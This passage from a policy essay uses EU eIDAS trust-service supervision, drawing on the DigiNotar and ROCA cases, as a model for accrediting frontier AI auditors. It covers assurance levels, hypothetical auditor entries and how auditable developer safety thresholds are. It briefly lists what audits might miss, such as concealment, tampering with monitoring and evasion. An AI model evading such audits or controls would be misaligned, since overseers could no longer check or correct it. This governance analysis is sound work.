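DigiNotar had noticed the break-in on 19 July. It revoked the false certificates it knew of, hired a security firm, and by the end of the month believed the matter was under control. It did not tell the government. The public learned of the attack only after someone posted the false Google certificate online on 28 August. Within days Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, permanently removed DigiNotar from its software. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) listed DigiNotar's failure to notify Mozilla as the first of three reasons.

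OPTA ended the registration on 14 September, about two weeks after Mozilla acted. *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012), its ruling on an objection by DigiNotar's bankruptcy trustee, explains that OPTA had no authority over website certificates, so it first had to establish that the qualified certificates were unsafe too. Fox-IT had found no proof that the intruder forged any qualified certificates. But the intruder had taken control of all eight certificate servers, including the one for qualified certificates, and had tampered with the logs, so nobody could rule out forgery.

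Ending DigiNotar's registration also caused harm. The company had issued about 4,200 qualified certificates, according to Threatpost's *Dutch Regulator Bars DigiNotar From Issuing Qualified Certificates*, and their owners had to replace them. Associations of notaries and bailiffs went to court to keep theirs until they had new ones, but lost.

Some of the weaknesses were basic. A single username and an easily guessed password gave access to all the certificate servers, which had no antivirus software. OPTA said it would have found DigiNotar in breach of the rule on secure systems even without the break-in. When the trustee objected that the audits had never flagged the shared login domain, OPTA answered that an auditor's silence about a security measure does not prove that the measure meets the standard. That answer is reasonable, but relying parties usually have no other evidence.

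It is less clear what PwC did wrong, if anything. Its 2010 certificate does not show whether its staff tried the passwords, or whether the weak one was already in use. A 2012 letter to the Dutch parliament (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*) called for audits to pay more attention to computer systems alongside management systems. Auditors were also reporting only departures from the standard, so the supervisor could not see what they had tested. When someone on a Mozilla mailing list asked whether Mozilla would keep accepting PwC's reports, Wilson (2011) replied "TBD" (to be determined).

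The authorities had made little use of their own powers. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx 2012), a study by the Dutch government's audit service, found that every public body involved had trusted the auditor, partly because the auditor was accredited. Auditors never made unannounced visits. OPTA, the supervisor, usually asked for the year's audit reports around August, and when the crisis broke it had not yet requested the March report on DigiNotar. Accreditation seems to have made OPTA less watchful, which is a risk in any system where a supervisor relies on accredited auditors.

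In the Dutch reforms that followed, OPTA was to start visiting providers itself, and companies that issued certificates for government use had to pay for a simulated attack on their systems every year. The minister decided against having the state take over the audits because that would threaten the already scarce expertise in Dutch companies. The Netherlands also pressed for EU rules on website certificates. eIDAS introduced these three years later, along with a duty to report breaches and a full audit every two years. The Dutch cycle had been three years, with partial audits in between. Assessors must now also explain how they chose their samples, which partly addresses the minister's complaint.

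### The flaw in Estonia's identity cards

DigiNotar's auditor could have found the weak password with an ordinary check. The ROCA flaw, discovered in 2017, was much harder to find.

Estonians sign documents with a state identity card whose chip holds their secret keys. *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card* (Schneier, 2017) quotes a statement that a research team warned the Estonian authorities on 30 August 2017 of a weakness in almost 750,000 cards, all issued since October 2014. The authorities later put the number at 800,000, in a country of about 1.3 million people.

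The researchers, mostly from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, had been studying how chips choose keys. To make a key pair of the type used on the cards, a chip starts with two large prime numbers, which it should pick unpredictably. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) showed that a software library from Infineon, a major chip maker, picked them from far too narrow a range. An attacker could therefore calculate a person's secret key from the public one. Ansper (2017) estimated that this would take about 140 years of processor time per key. That is too long for forging signatures in bulk, but someone who wanted one particular person's key could spread the work over thousands of rented processors and finish in weeks.

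CRoCS's *Public disclosure*, by the researchers' laboratory, reports that the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under the American standard for cryptographic equipment and at a high level of the Common Criteria, an international product-security scheme. Evaluators had therefore certified chips with the flaw for five years, and evidently none of them ran a test that exposed it. An honest and competent laboratory could have passed such a chip. Stricter accreditation would not have helped much, because laboratories did not have to be able to run the missing test.

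Estonia handled the discovery well. It first restricted access to the database of public keys, which an attacker would have needed. It then developed an update that cardholders could install from a home computer to give their cards a different type of key. In November it suspended the certificates on 760,000 cards. The prime minister, quoted in ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president*, said the government knew of no identity theft but the threat had become real.

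Existing signatures remained usable. Estonia had always timestamped its legally binding signatures, so signers could prove they had signed before the flaw became known, as Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* explains.

The official warning system did worse. According to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), neither the manufacturer nor the international notification channels alerted Estonia in time. The authority thought these channels were better suited to incidents that had already done damage than to weaknesses that might cause it. At least a billion chips worldwide had the flaw, including some in identity documents in Austria, Italy, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. A trusted list could not have warned anyone, because the fault was in the card, not in the company that issued the certificate.

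Outsiders found more faults later. In *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, Parsovs (2020) reported that a separate manufacturing error had put corrupted public keys into some certificates. Parsovs recovered the full secret key in one case.

Product certification may still be useful. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of more than 25 years of Common Criteria certificates, found that for most types of requirement, products certified to stricter levels had fewer and less severe known vulnerabilities. This is only a correlation, and companies that apply for strict certification may build better products anyway. The study also found that laboratories often keep their methods and results confidential and that the laboratory that first tested a product usually does the later checks, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests.

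### When the browsers disagreed with the list

Browser makers have twice removed a company from their own lists while an EU government still listed it as qualified. In 2019 Mozilla removed Certinomis, which belonged to the French postal group. In 2021 Google and Mozilla stopped accepting website certificates from Camerfirma, a Spanish company founded by chambers of commerce. Both companies stayed on their countries' trusted lists afterwards.

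Neither removal followed an attack like the one on DigiNotar. Mozilla objected that Certinomis kept issuing certificates that broke the industry's rules and had vouched for StartCom, an issuer Mozilla had already stopped trusting. Mozilla also published a list of more than two dozen problems with Camerfirma, dating back to 2017. Many were small technical errors, but it counted against the company that similar errors recurred after it had promised to fix them, and that it poorly supervised other firms that issued certificates under its authority.

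Unlike browser makers, a supervisory body has to decide whether a provider has broken the eIDAS rules seriously enough to lose its status. Most of what Certinomis and Camerfirma did as qualified providers concerned signatures, seals and timestamps, which browsers do not check. A company can be careless with website certificates and still identify its signature customers properly, so the removals do not prove that the French and Spanish authorities were wrong.

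The browser makers also had better evidence. Since 2018 Google's Chrome has required new website certificates to appear in public logs, where anyone can search them for mistakes. Volunteers did so and questioned the companies that issued the certificates on a public mailing list. An assessor who visits once a year and tests a sample sees much less. Signature certificates have no comparable public log, partly because they contain people's names, so outsiders can't check them in the same way.

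The browser makers are hardly neutral judges, though. They are mostly large American companies, no European authority appointed them, and they can end a provider's business in website certificates by removing it from their lists. This was one reason the European Commission wanted to limit their discretion.

### The dispute over Article 45

eIDAS had created a qualified certificate for websites in 2014, but browsers gave it no special treatment. In June 2021 the Commission proposed, in a new version of Article 45, that browsers should have to recognise these certificates and show users the identity of the website's owner. An issuer on any national trusted list would then have a claim to recognition in every browser.

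Several hundred security researchers signed an open letter objecting to the draft in November 2023, when negotiations were nearly finished. They argued that it would force browsers to trust any issuer that a member state had approved, and forbid browsers from imposing stricter security checks than the EU's. A government that controlled or pressured an issuer could obtain a false certificate for any website and use it to read its citizens' traffic. The attack on users in Iran also relied on false certificates, but the attackers had to break into DigiNotar to get them.

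The Commission replied that the certificates were meant to show who was behind a website, and that browser makers would keep control over how they secured connections. A recital in the final text, which became law in 2024, supports this reading by leaving browser makers free to protect web traffic with the methods they consider most appropriate. But recitals only guide the interpretation of a law, and the critics had wanted the guarantee in the article itself.

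The law now requires browsers to recognise qualified website certificates and display the identity data in them. Under an exception in the new Article 45a, a browser maker with substantiated concerns about a security breach affecting particular certificates may take precautions against them. It must then notify the Commission, the supervisory body, the issuer and the certificate's owner in writing. The supervisory body investigates, and if it decides not to withdraw the certificates' qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end its precautions.

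DigiNotar's false Google certificate would easily meet this test, but Camerfirma's record might not, since it consisted mainly of small errors and broken promises over several years. The new rule changes little in practice if browser makers can use the recital to keep such a company out of the part of the browser that secures connections. Otherwise, the authorities that kept Certinomis and Camerfirma on their lists make the final decision.

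### What the incident figures measure

Each supervisory body sends ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a yearly summary of the security incidents that providers have reported. *Annual Report Trust Services Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) gives the figures for 2024, and the 2023 edition (Lulé, 2024) gives those for 2023.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that sent a summary | 30 | 24 |
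| Incidents | 63 | 44 |
| Supervisory bodies reporting no incidents | 18 of 27 | 12 of 24 |
| Incidents caused by system failures | 40 | 28 |
| Incidents caused by malicious actions | 9 | 6 |
| User hours lost | 3,184 million | 618 million |

The fall from 63 to 44 does not show that services became safer, because six member states had not sent their 2024 figures when ENISA wrote its report. The six malicious incidents account for 571 million of the 618 million hours lost, so the total depends heavily on a few events. Naydenov and colleagues add that countries need to assess the severity of incidents more consistently.

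Most reported incidents have little to do with whether an auditor did a good job. The largest group is system failures, such as server breakdowns and software bugs. ENISA's examples include an overloaded system that stopped people from signing for a while. A well-audited provider will still have outages, which a badly audited one may avoid if its machines are reliable. Providers also can't report failures they haven't noticed, so Farol would have had nothing to report if it had unknowingly given certificates to a hundred fraudsters.

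A report of zero incidents from a supervisory body is also hard to interpret, because the country's providers may have had a good year, have few customers, or not report their incidents. In 2023, by Lulé's count, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway together accounted for 21 incidents, while 18 EU countries, some of them far larger, reported none. (The breakdown by country adds up to 67 incidents, four more than the total.) It seems unlikely that trust services are so much worse in those three countries, which may simply report more.

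In 2024 qualified services accounted for 37 of the 44 incidents, or 84 per cent. The report does not give the number of users or transactions for either group, so nobody can calculate whether qualified services, which are audited, had a higher incident rate than non-qualified ones. Qualified providers also face closer supervision and may be more inclined to report incidents.

ENISA could not use its data to judge assessors even if every country reported perfectly. It publishes the figures without naming providers or countries, and they do not show who audited each provider or when. The 2023 analysis also leaves out the one report of a threat or vulnerability that had not yet caused an incident, the category that would include a flaw like ROCA.

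### Uneven supervision

The Commission evaluated eIDAS in 2021 and found that national authorities applied the same rules differently, notably on identifying customers remotely. Some countries accepted video calls for issuing qualified certificates, while others rejected them or set their own conditions, so a method that satisfied an assessor in one country could fail in another. Assessors also used different assessment schemes.

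These differences matter more under eIDAS than they would in a national system, because the Finnish wholesaler depends on the Portuguese authority even if his own is stricter. A provider may also be able to establish itself in a country where the supervisor is less demanding. The rule against competition between accreditation bodies does not prevent this, because it covers the bodies that approve assessors, not the authorities that approve providers.

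The Commission's 2025 regulation on assessors should narrow the differences between schemes, but it is too recent to tell whether it has made audits more alike. It also does not give a small supervisory body more staff to read the reports.

Supervisory bodies could measure the quality of audits directly by using their power to order extra ones. They could send a second assessor to a random sample of providers soon after the regular audit and count the serious faults the first assessor missed. A few dozen repeat audits a year across the EU, with published results, would give better evidence about assessors than all 287 incidents ENISA recorded from 2017 to 2024.

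## Which parts of the model could apply to AI auditors?

Under eIDAS, accreditors approve the assessors, and supervisory bodies approve the trust-service providers that the assessors audit. An AI auditor could take the role of either an assessor or a provider.

If the AI auditor takes the assessor's place, the developer is in Farol's position. The auditor examines the developer, and a public authority reads the report and decides whether to list the developer. If the AI auditor takes Farol's place instead, someone else has to audit the auditor, and the list names auditors. The developer is then more like the cannery director, who pays Farol for a statement that strangers will rely on.

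| | Developer list | Auditor list |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI auditor | Conformity assessment body | Listed provider |
| Role of the developer | Listed provider | The auditor's customer |
| Who checks the auditor | National accreditation body | A separate assessor and the supervisory body |
| What the supervisory body decides | Whether the developer meets the safety requirements | Whether the auditor is competent and independent |
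| What a hospital learns from an entry | An authority found that this developer met the requirements on a given date | An authority had approved this auditor for this type of assessment on the date of its report |
| What the hospital still doesn't know | Who audited the developer, and how thoroughly | What the auditor found |

A list of developers would give the hospital a simpler answer, and the public could rely on a public authority instead of directly on an auditor that the developer pays. But the authority would have to decide which safeguards are adequate for a frontier model. It would also have to revise the list constantly, because an entry is of little use unless it specifies the model.

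An auditor list requires less of the authority, which only has to judge whether a firm can do a particular kind of assessment well and impartially. A customer such as a hospital then has to read the auditor's report itself. A government can set up an auditor list before it has decided what makes a model safe enough, so the list is the more realistic place to start. It would also fill a gap in the EU system, which has no signed public list of assessors.

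AI auditors would still need to be audited themselves. If there are only a dozen of them, it would hardly be worth creating a separate group of firms to do this, and a public body would probably audit them itself. Auditors then couldn't choose a lenient examiner. But under eIDAS, the supervisory body can disagree with the assessor's report, and that second opinion would be lost if one body did both jobs.

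### Earlier proposals

A search found no published proposal to use eIDAS as the model for approving AI auditors, so this comparison appears to be new. Existing proposals draw mainly on financial auditing and product safety.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 American audit regimes, from nursing homes to sweet factories. Ten used third-party auditors. In six of those ten, the audited company chose and paid its auditor, and all six required some form of accreditation. In the other four, a regulator chose the auditor, and none required accreditation. Governments seem to require accreditation when they let companies hire their own auditors, though this pattern doesn't show that accreditation removes the conflict of interest.

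Raji and colleagues wanted accreditation for AI auditors, preferably through a professional organisation, and an oversight board to discipline them. They were less keen on state licences. Licensing tends to reduce the supply of a service, and studies of accountants, dentists and teachers are mixed on whether it improves quality.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) reports a survey of 152 people involved in auditing algorithms, 56 of whom had worked on an audit. Formal accreditation was among the three least popular of 13 policies, and 75 respondents ranked it last. The survey was largely about bias in systems such as hiring tools, so it is weak evidence of what auditors of frontier AI would think today.

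Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommended considering accreditation, because many auditors doubted that their peers were rigorous. They feared, however, that it would become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists, independent researchers and community groups. A law on AI auditors could address the second fear by following eIDAS, which lets non-qualified providers keep selling signatures. It could reserve certain legal effects for approved auditors and leave everyone else free to test models and publish the results.

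The most detailed plan for frontier AI comes from Brundage and colleagues. Their accreditation programme would have a basic tier, covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialist endorsements above it. People without accreditation could still join an audit in a limited role. The "auditor of auditors" would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after Enron to oversee the auditors of listed companies. It would set standards subject to government approval, check that auditors follow them, and fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. The plan is close to a system for listing approved auditors, but it does not include a list.

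In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) instead draws on the EU's rules for notified bodies and would apply similar accreditation and independence requirements to AI auditors. The paper's main argument is about liability.

### Approval for named types of assessment

An eIDAS assessor's accreditation specifies which of fourteen services it covers. For AI auditors, Brundage and colleagues suggest six possible endorsements: capability evaluation, alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended), control (whether safeguards would hold if the model pursued other goals), information security, cybersecurity and biosecurity. These areas are harder to separate than the eIDAS services because some of them overlap. For example, testing whether a model can help make a pathogen requires expertise in both capability evaluation and biosecurity.

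Audits also differ in depth, which is where the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) come in:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Tests found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between written policy and practice; deliberate concealment |
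| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the system's internals, training logs, incident records and staff | The company's own tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release rules | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model and authority to examine any decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion |
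| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even on the assumption that it wants to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues estimate very loosely that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They estimate that the upper levels would cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of that year and the upper levels in 2027 at the earliest.

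The levels matter for approval because a team that can run good tests over three weeks may have no secure place to keep training logs and nobody who can interview managers. An approval should therefore name both a subject and a level. Combining six subjects with the two lower levels gives twelve possible approvals, about as many as the EU has for trust services.

The authority needs a definition of each type of assessment and some way to tell whether an applicant can do it, which is difficult while standards are missing. The main drawback of dividing the work is that it can leave some risks that nobody checks. For example, an expert on cyberattacks and an expert on data centres may each assume that the other has checked who can copy the model. Brundage and colleagues would make a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit.

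### Marlpit's entry

Marlpit, a hypothetical firm in Ghent, applies in 2028 to join a hypothetical Belgian list of AI auditors. Its founders are former penetration testers who are good at determining whether an AI model can find and exploit software flaws, but the firm employs no biologists.

The authority has Marlpit test a model that the authority has already tested, and compares the results. European accreditors would have some experience with such work. European Accreditation's *European Commission and Stakeholders* notes that laboratories need accreditation under the EU's scheme for certifying the cybersecurity of chips, smartcards and software. But those laboratories test whether a product resists attacks, while Marlpit tests whether a model can carry them out.

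On 1 March 2029 Marlpit's entry looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Auditor | Marlpit's registered name, company number and address |
| Digital identity | The public key for checking the seal on Marlpit's reports |
| Model capabilities: cyberattacks | Granted at AAL-1 since 8 May 2028 and at AAL-2 since 15 January 2029 |
| Model capabilities: biological weapons | Not approved |
| Protection of model weights | Withdrawn since 20 November 2028; granted at AAL-1 from 8 May 2028 |

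A developer publishes two Marlpit reports on its new model, both dated 10 February 2029. One covers cyberattacks at AAL-2 and the other covers biological weapons. A hospital's software confirms that both seals are genuine, accepts the first report, and marks the second as outside Marlpit's approval. The second report may still be excellent, but nobody has confirmed that Marlpit is competent to write it.

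The EU's lists have no equivalent of the "not approved" line, because they omit services for which a provider never obtained approval. Without it, a hospital that saw Marlpit's cyberattack approval might assume that the approval covered dangerous capabilities in general. The line doesn't show whether Marlpit was refused approval or never applied. Publishing refusals would give readers more information, but might discourage firms from applying.

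Marlpit could instead bring in a laboratory with the missing approval. The European Commission lets eIDAS assessors subcontract parts of an assessment if the subcontractor meets the standard for that activity, which for testing is ISO/IEC 17025. A biological laboratory could write and seal its own part of the report while Marlpit, as lead auditor, takes responsibility for the whole report. The laboratory would also need good security, because the test questions and answers could help someone build a weapon.

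Even with both approvals, no entry would cover a claim that the model is safe. Langenbucher expects readers to still mistake a narrow certificate for a broad endorsement. A precise entry helps the hospital's software more than it helps a patient who sees "independently audited" on a website.

### Approval before work starts

ENISA describes eIDAS as a "pre-authorisation model". Under an AI equivalent, a report would count as an approved audit only if its author was already on the list of approved auditors.

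For this to work, an approved audit has to have some legal or contractual effect, as a qualified signature does. It could satisfy a legal duty to be audited, or a condition in a government contract, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. Otherwise, auditors have little reason to apply for approval.

New auditors also need a way to qualify. They could count work done under an approved auditor's supervision, just as eIDAS lets new assessors count related experience.

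The main drawback is delay. eIDAS allows a wait of three months, which would have been too long for the six companies that promised in December 2026 to hire auditors within the month. An authority could grant provisional approval at AAL-1 while it examines an auditor for AAL-2. It could also pick people as it needs them instead of keeping a standing list. The Commission's own evaluations of general-purpose models work roughly this way, under rules on appointing independent experts that have applied since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

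### Dated status and history

This is the easiest component to copy. The format and software exist, and Marlpit could seal its reports with a certificate from any qualified trust-service provider. The authority would need to publish a new list promptly after every change, and auditors would need to timestamp their reports so that an auditor that had lost approval could not backdate a report to when it was still approved.

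But a status history is less useful for audits than for signatures. The bank that checked the baker's lease wanted to know whether her signature was valid on one day in March 2028, and the answer will never change. The hospital wants to know whether the model it uses now is safe. Marlpit may have had approval on 10 February, but if the developer changed the model on 20 February, the report describes a system the hospital no longer uses.

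Audit reports therefore need a status of their own. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification". Each certificate would specify the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and would be flagged or downgraded when one of them changes. They also imagine a public tracker showing each developer's lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. Raji and colleagues had earlier called for a register of audit results, at least in summary, so that companies could not hide bad results.

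The main difficulty with live certification is deciding which changes to a system matter, since even a small change to a model's instructions can have large effects. Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no agreement yet on what should trigger a new audit. If the threshold is too low, certificates will lapse very often, but if it is too high, they will stay valid after the systems they describe have changed significantly.

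### Surveillance

An eIDAS assessor returns every year. The authority that runs an auditor list would watch Marlpit at work, read its files, and sometimes repeat one of its audits to see whether the result is the same.

The evidence from financial auditing is encouraging. Raji and colleagues cite one study in which PCAOB inspections improved audit quality by prompting weaker auditors to leave the market, and another in which auditors open to inspection did better work than those the board was not allowed to inspect. In a market with very few auditors, though, losing the weaker ones could leave developers with almost no choice.

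Some visits should be unannounced. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients found cleaner during inspection periods.

To repeat an audit, the authority needs the same access to the developer's systems that the auditor had, so the law would have to require developers to grant it. The authority also needs staff as skilled as the auditors, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Salaries are probably the largest cost of the whole model. Brundage and colleagues prefer a non-profit body to a government department partly because a non-profit could pay higher salaries.

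The authority must then decide how much to publish. The PCAOB keeps certain defects confidential if the audit firm corrects them within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to correct them, but a relying party can go a year without learning of a problem, much as Farol's entry read "granted" for twelve weeks after a bad report.

### Notice of changes

Qualified providers must give a month's notice of changes to their services. An AI auditor could give the same notice of changes that affect its competence or independence, such as a new owner, a large new client or the loss of important staff. Marlpit told the authority, as it was required to, that the only two people who could check the protection of model weights had left to join a developer, and it lost its approval for that work. The authority has to define which changes count, and reporting them adds a modest amount of paperwork.

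The same rule would be much harder to apply to a list of developers. A month is a long time in AI development, and a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in its safeguards should correct it the same day, so the rule would at least need an exception for urgent repairs. For routine changes, software that compares the running system with the audited one would be more practical than letters to an authority.

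### Complaints

The European Commission requires every eIDAS scheme to have a procedure for complaints about how assessors apply it. People could similarly complain about careless AI audits to the authority or to whoever maintains the scheme.

Raji and colleagues describe research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' results at their next inspection. They also found evidence that people in low-income and minority areas were less likely to complain about problems such as bad roads, so a lack of complaints does not prove that nothing is wrong.

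Employees of the developer or the auditor are best placed to notice a bad AI audit. A hospital that uses the model sees only a summary of the report, so it cannot tell if the auditor skipped half the tests. Employees who use a complaints procedure therefore need legal protection, even if they have signed confidentiality agreements. Some complaints will be malicious. A developer that dislikes an honest report could tie up a small auditor for months by complaining about it, so the authority should be able to dismiss weak complaints quickly.

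### Withdrawal

Like a supervisory body under eIDAS, the authority should be able to withdraw approval for one type of work and leave the rest in place, as it did with Marlpit. Deciding what justifies withdrawal is harder. Raji and colleagues report that the American food regulator may withdraw accreditation from an auditor that refuses to hand over its records, or that certified a supplier later linked to an outbreak of illness. The rule on records would apply directly to AI auditors. If a developer that passed an audit is later linked to harm, however, that should perhaps prompt only an investigation of the auditor, because even a careful AAL-1 audit can miss what a developer conceals.

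When an auditor loses its approval, the authority must also decide whether its old reports remain valid. When Farol loses its status, signatures its customers have already made can still count as qualified. The same rule would be dangerous for an auditor that lost its approval for faking tests. The authority would need the power to revoke individual reports, much as Farol can revoke a certificate, and to publish the revocations where a relying party's software will find them.

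When an accreditor tells an assessor to adapt to a changed standard, the European Commission requires the assessor to explain to the providers it has audited how this may affect them. AI developers would need similar warning before any withdrawal of an auditor's accreditation, because they would bear most of the burden. They may have to find a new auditor halfway through an audit, and in a small market there may not be one. The Dutch notaries who lost their DigiNotar certificates, by contrast, had other providers to turn to.

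### An exit plan

An AI auditor would need a termination plan like Farol's. Its records would include its tests, the model's answers and notes of interviews. Without these records, nobody could check years later whether a report had been justified, for example in a lawsuit.

Farol's records went to another provider in Lisbon, but Marlpit's would be harder to hand to a competitor because they contain the developer's trade secrets and perhaps instructions for attacking computers. They should not go back to the developer either, since it might have a motive to get rid of them. The plan needs a custodian that both sides can accept, such as the authority, and audit contracts that permit the transfer. The custodian would have to store the material securely for many years and would be one more place from which it could leak.

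### Presumed fault

If Marlpit were on an auditor list, it would face the same presumption of fault as Farol, because it has the records of its tests and the hospital does not.

Some legal scholars have argued for strict liability in financial markets, which would make auditors or credit-rating agencies pay for certain losses even if they had been careful. They expect this would lead auditors and agencies to take the best possible precautions, and courts would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care. Langenbucher argues against copying this for AI. AI laws are full of vague terms, which makes the outcome of a lawsuit hard to predict and insurance expensive. An AI auditor usually sees only part of a system, so another party could often have prevented the harm at lower cost. Auditors who fear liability may also demand precautions that cost more than they are worth. Neither Germany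 nor the United States made auditors strictly liable to investors, even after the Wirecard and Enron scandals.

Presumed fault is milder, because a careful auditor can escape liability. This weakens Langenbucher's second and third arguments, but the first still holds. Farol can prove its care by showing that its clerks checked every applicant against an identity card, as the standards require, but Marlpit would have to prove that it took proper care in a field with no agreed definition of it.

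Langenbucher recounts the case of TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body for PIP, a French company that made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine implants or read a manufacturer's business records. The court left compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court cleared TÜV Rheinland, while French courts found it negligent over the same certificates. eIDAS also leaves much of liability to national law, so national courts could still disagree in this way even under a common presumption of fault.

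The main drawback of presumed fault would be fewer auditors. A firm that earns $500,000 from an audit cannot pay for a disaster that costs billions, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They propose legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice, drafted so that victims still have someone to sue. A workable rule on presumed fault might cover only what the auditor controls, such as whether it ran the tests it reported and disclosed the limits of its access. It would also need compulsory insurance and a cap on damages.

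### Recognition across borders

Finland must recognise a qualified signature from Portugal. If AI audits worked the same way, a developer could hire one auditor for the whole EU. Accreditation already provides much of what this would require, including regular peer evaluation of the accreditors. European Accreditation's *EA INF 05* (2025) says national authorities should treat accreditation as the preferred evidence of an assessor's competence. The EU would have to add a common definition of each type of AI assessment and a legal duty to accept the results.

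Most frontier AI developers are in the United States or China, however, so recognition within Europe would help them less than recognition between continents, which is much harder to get. The United Kingdom kept a version of eIDAS after leaving the EU and recognises qualified services from the EU. But the EU does not automatically recognise British ones, as BSI, a British standards and certification company, notes. If two neighbours with almost the same law have not agreed on mutual recognition, the United States and the EU are unlikely to do so soon.

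Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint members to the board of the body that oversees auditors. More than one country might then accept the body's approvals, but governments would still have to agree on who may see which information. Export controls can prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information, and a government that regards a model's weights as a military secret will not give an auditor access to them just because another country has listed that auditor.

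Recognition also makes every country depend on the least careful authority in the group. Under eIDAS, the wholesaler bears that risk when he accepts a Portuguese signature, and his loss was €60,000. A poor audit of a frontier model could do far more damage, so governments would have good reason to recognise foreign approvals at AAL-1 first and keep control of deeper audits.

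## What standards could an AI auditor be accredited against?

The Belgian authority checked Marlpit's competence by comparing Marlpit's test results with its own. Accreditors normally also work from a written standard, which sets out what an assessment must cover and what counts as a failure. No such standard exists for frontier AI safety, and critics say this makes the accreditation model unworkable for now.

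Auditors are accredited to carry out a specific assessment, so somebody must first define it. The European Commission does this for eIDAS by listing standards for each of the fourteen qualified services, including four for timestamps. An accreditor can then check whether an assessor knows these standards and applies them correctly. Without similar standards for frontier models, two accredited auditors could examine the same model, each follow its own method faithfully, and reach opposite conclusions. The accreditor would have no basis for saying which was wrong, and a hospital would learn little more from the accreditation than from an entry in a register.

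### A deadline and a threshold

Suppose the baker in Porto loses her signing key and asks Farol at 10:00 on a Monday to revoke her certificate. eIDAS gives Farol 24 hours to publish the revocation, so an assessor only has to compare the times of the request and the publication in Farol's records. Farol passes if it published the revocation by 10:00 on Tuesday.

A draft revision of ETSI's standard for certificate issuers (ETSI, 2024) sets the 24-hour limit in requirement REV-6.2.4-03A, alongside related requirements. The provider must synchronise its clock with UTC, the international time standard, at least once every 24 hours. If it offers two ways of checking for revocations, the deadline applies to both. If a company asks Farol to schedule the revocation of a manager's certificate for her last day at work, the 24 hours may run from that day. The provider must also explain in advance what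 it will do if it cannot confirm within 24 hours that a request is genuine.

A Spanish provider fell short on that last point in 2025. According to *ANF AC* (pablo, 2025), the company's report to Mozilla, the company had promised in its published practices to record what it did in such a case and why, but had not explained what it would do. The auditor raised a non-conformity on 13 March, and the company resolved it by adding a procedure the next day. The fault affected no certificates. eIDAS assessors therefore use judgement too, in this case about whether a description was detailed enough, but both sides could see from the standard what the description had to cover.

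Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, is harder to audit. One of its thresholds concerns AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Suppose a trial finds that science graduates who use the model complete a third more laboratory steps than graduates who use only a search engine. One assessor might call that significant help, while another might object that no one in either group completed the hardest steps. The policy gives no figure that would settle the disagreement, and nobody can test the threshold directly by letting people build a weapon.

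Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. It adds that different parties may have very different views of what good risk assessment is. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that this decision required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

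Some thresholds are easier to test. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the company's "Critical" level, one of which is to find previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them without human help. An assessor can at least check whether an attack works. But the announcement does not define "many" or "hardened", and in August 2026 OpenAI concluded only that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in its Astra model.

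The same safety frameworks also contain promises that an assessor could check with a calendar:

| Requirement | Can an assessor mark it pass or fail? |
|---|---|
| eIDAS: publish a revocation within 24 hours | Yes, from two times in the records |
| ETSI: explain what happens if the provider cannot confirm a request in time | Mostly, though the assessor must judge whether the explanation is detailed enough |
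| Anthropic: publish a risk report every three to six months | Yes, from the dates |
| Anthropic: share the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees | Yes, from access records |
| OpenAI: treat a model as Critical if it can attack many hardened systems unaided | Partly, since each attack either works or fails, but "many" and "hardened" are open to interpretation |
| Anthropic: apply extra protections if a model can "significantly help" people with basic training to make such weapons | Only the protections, because there is no agreed measure of significant help |

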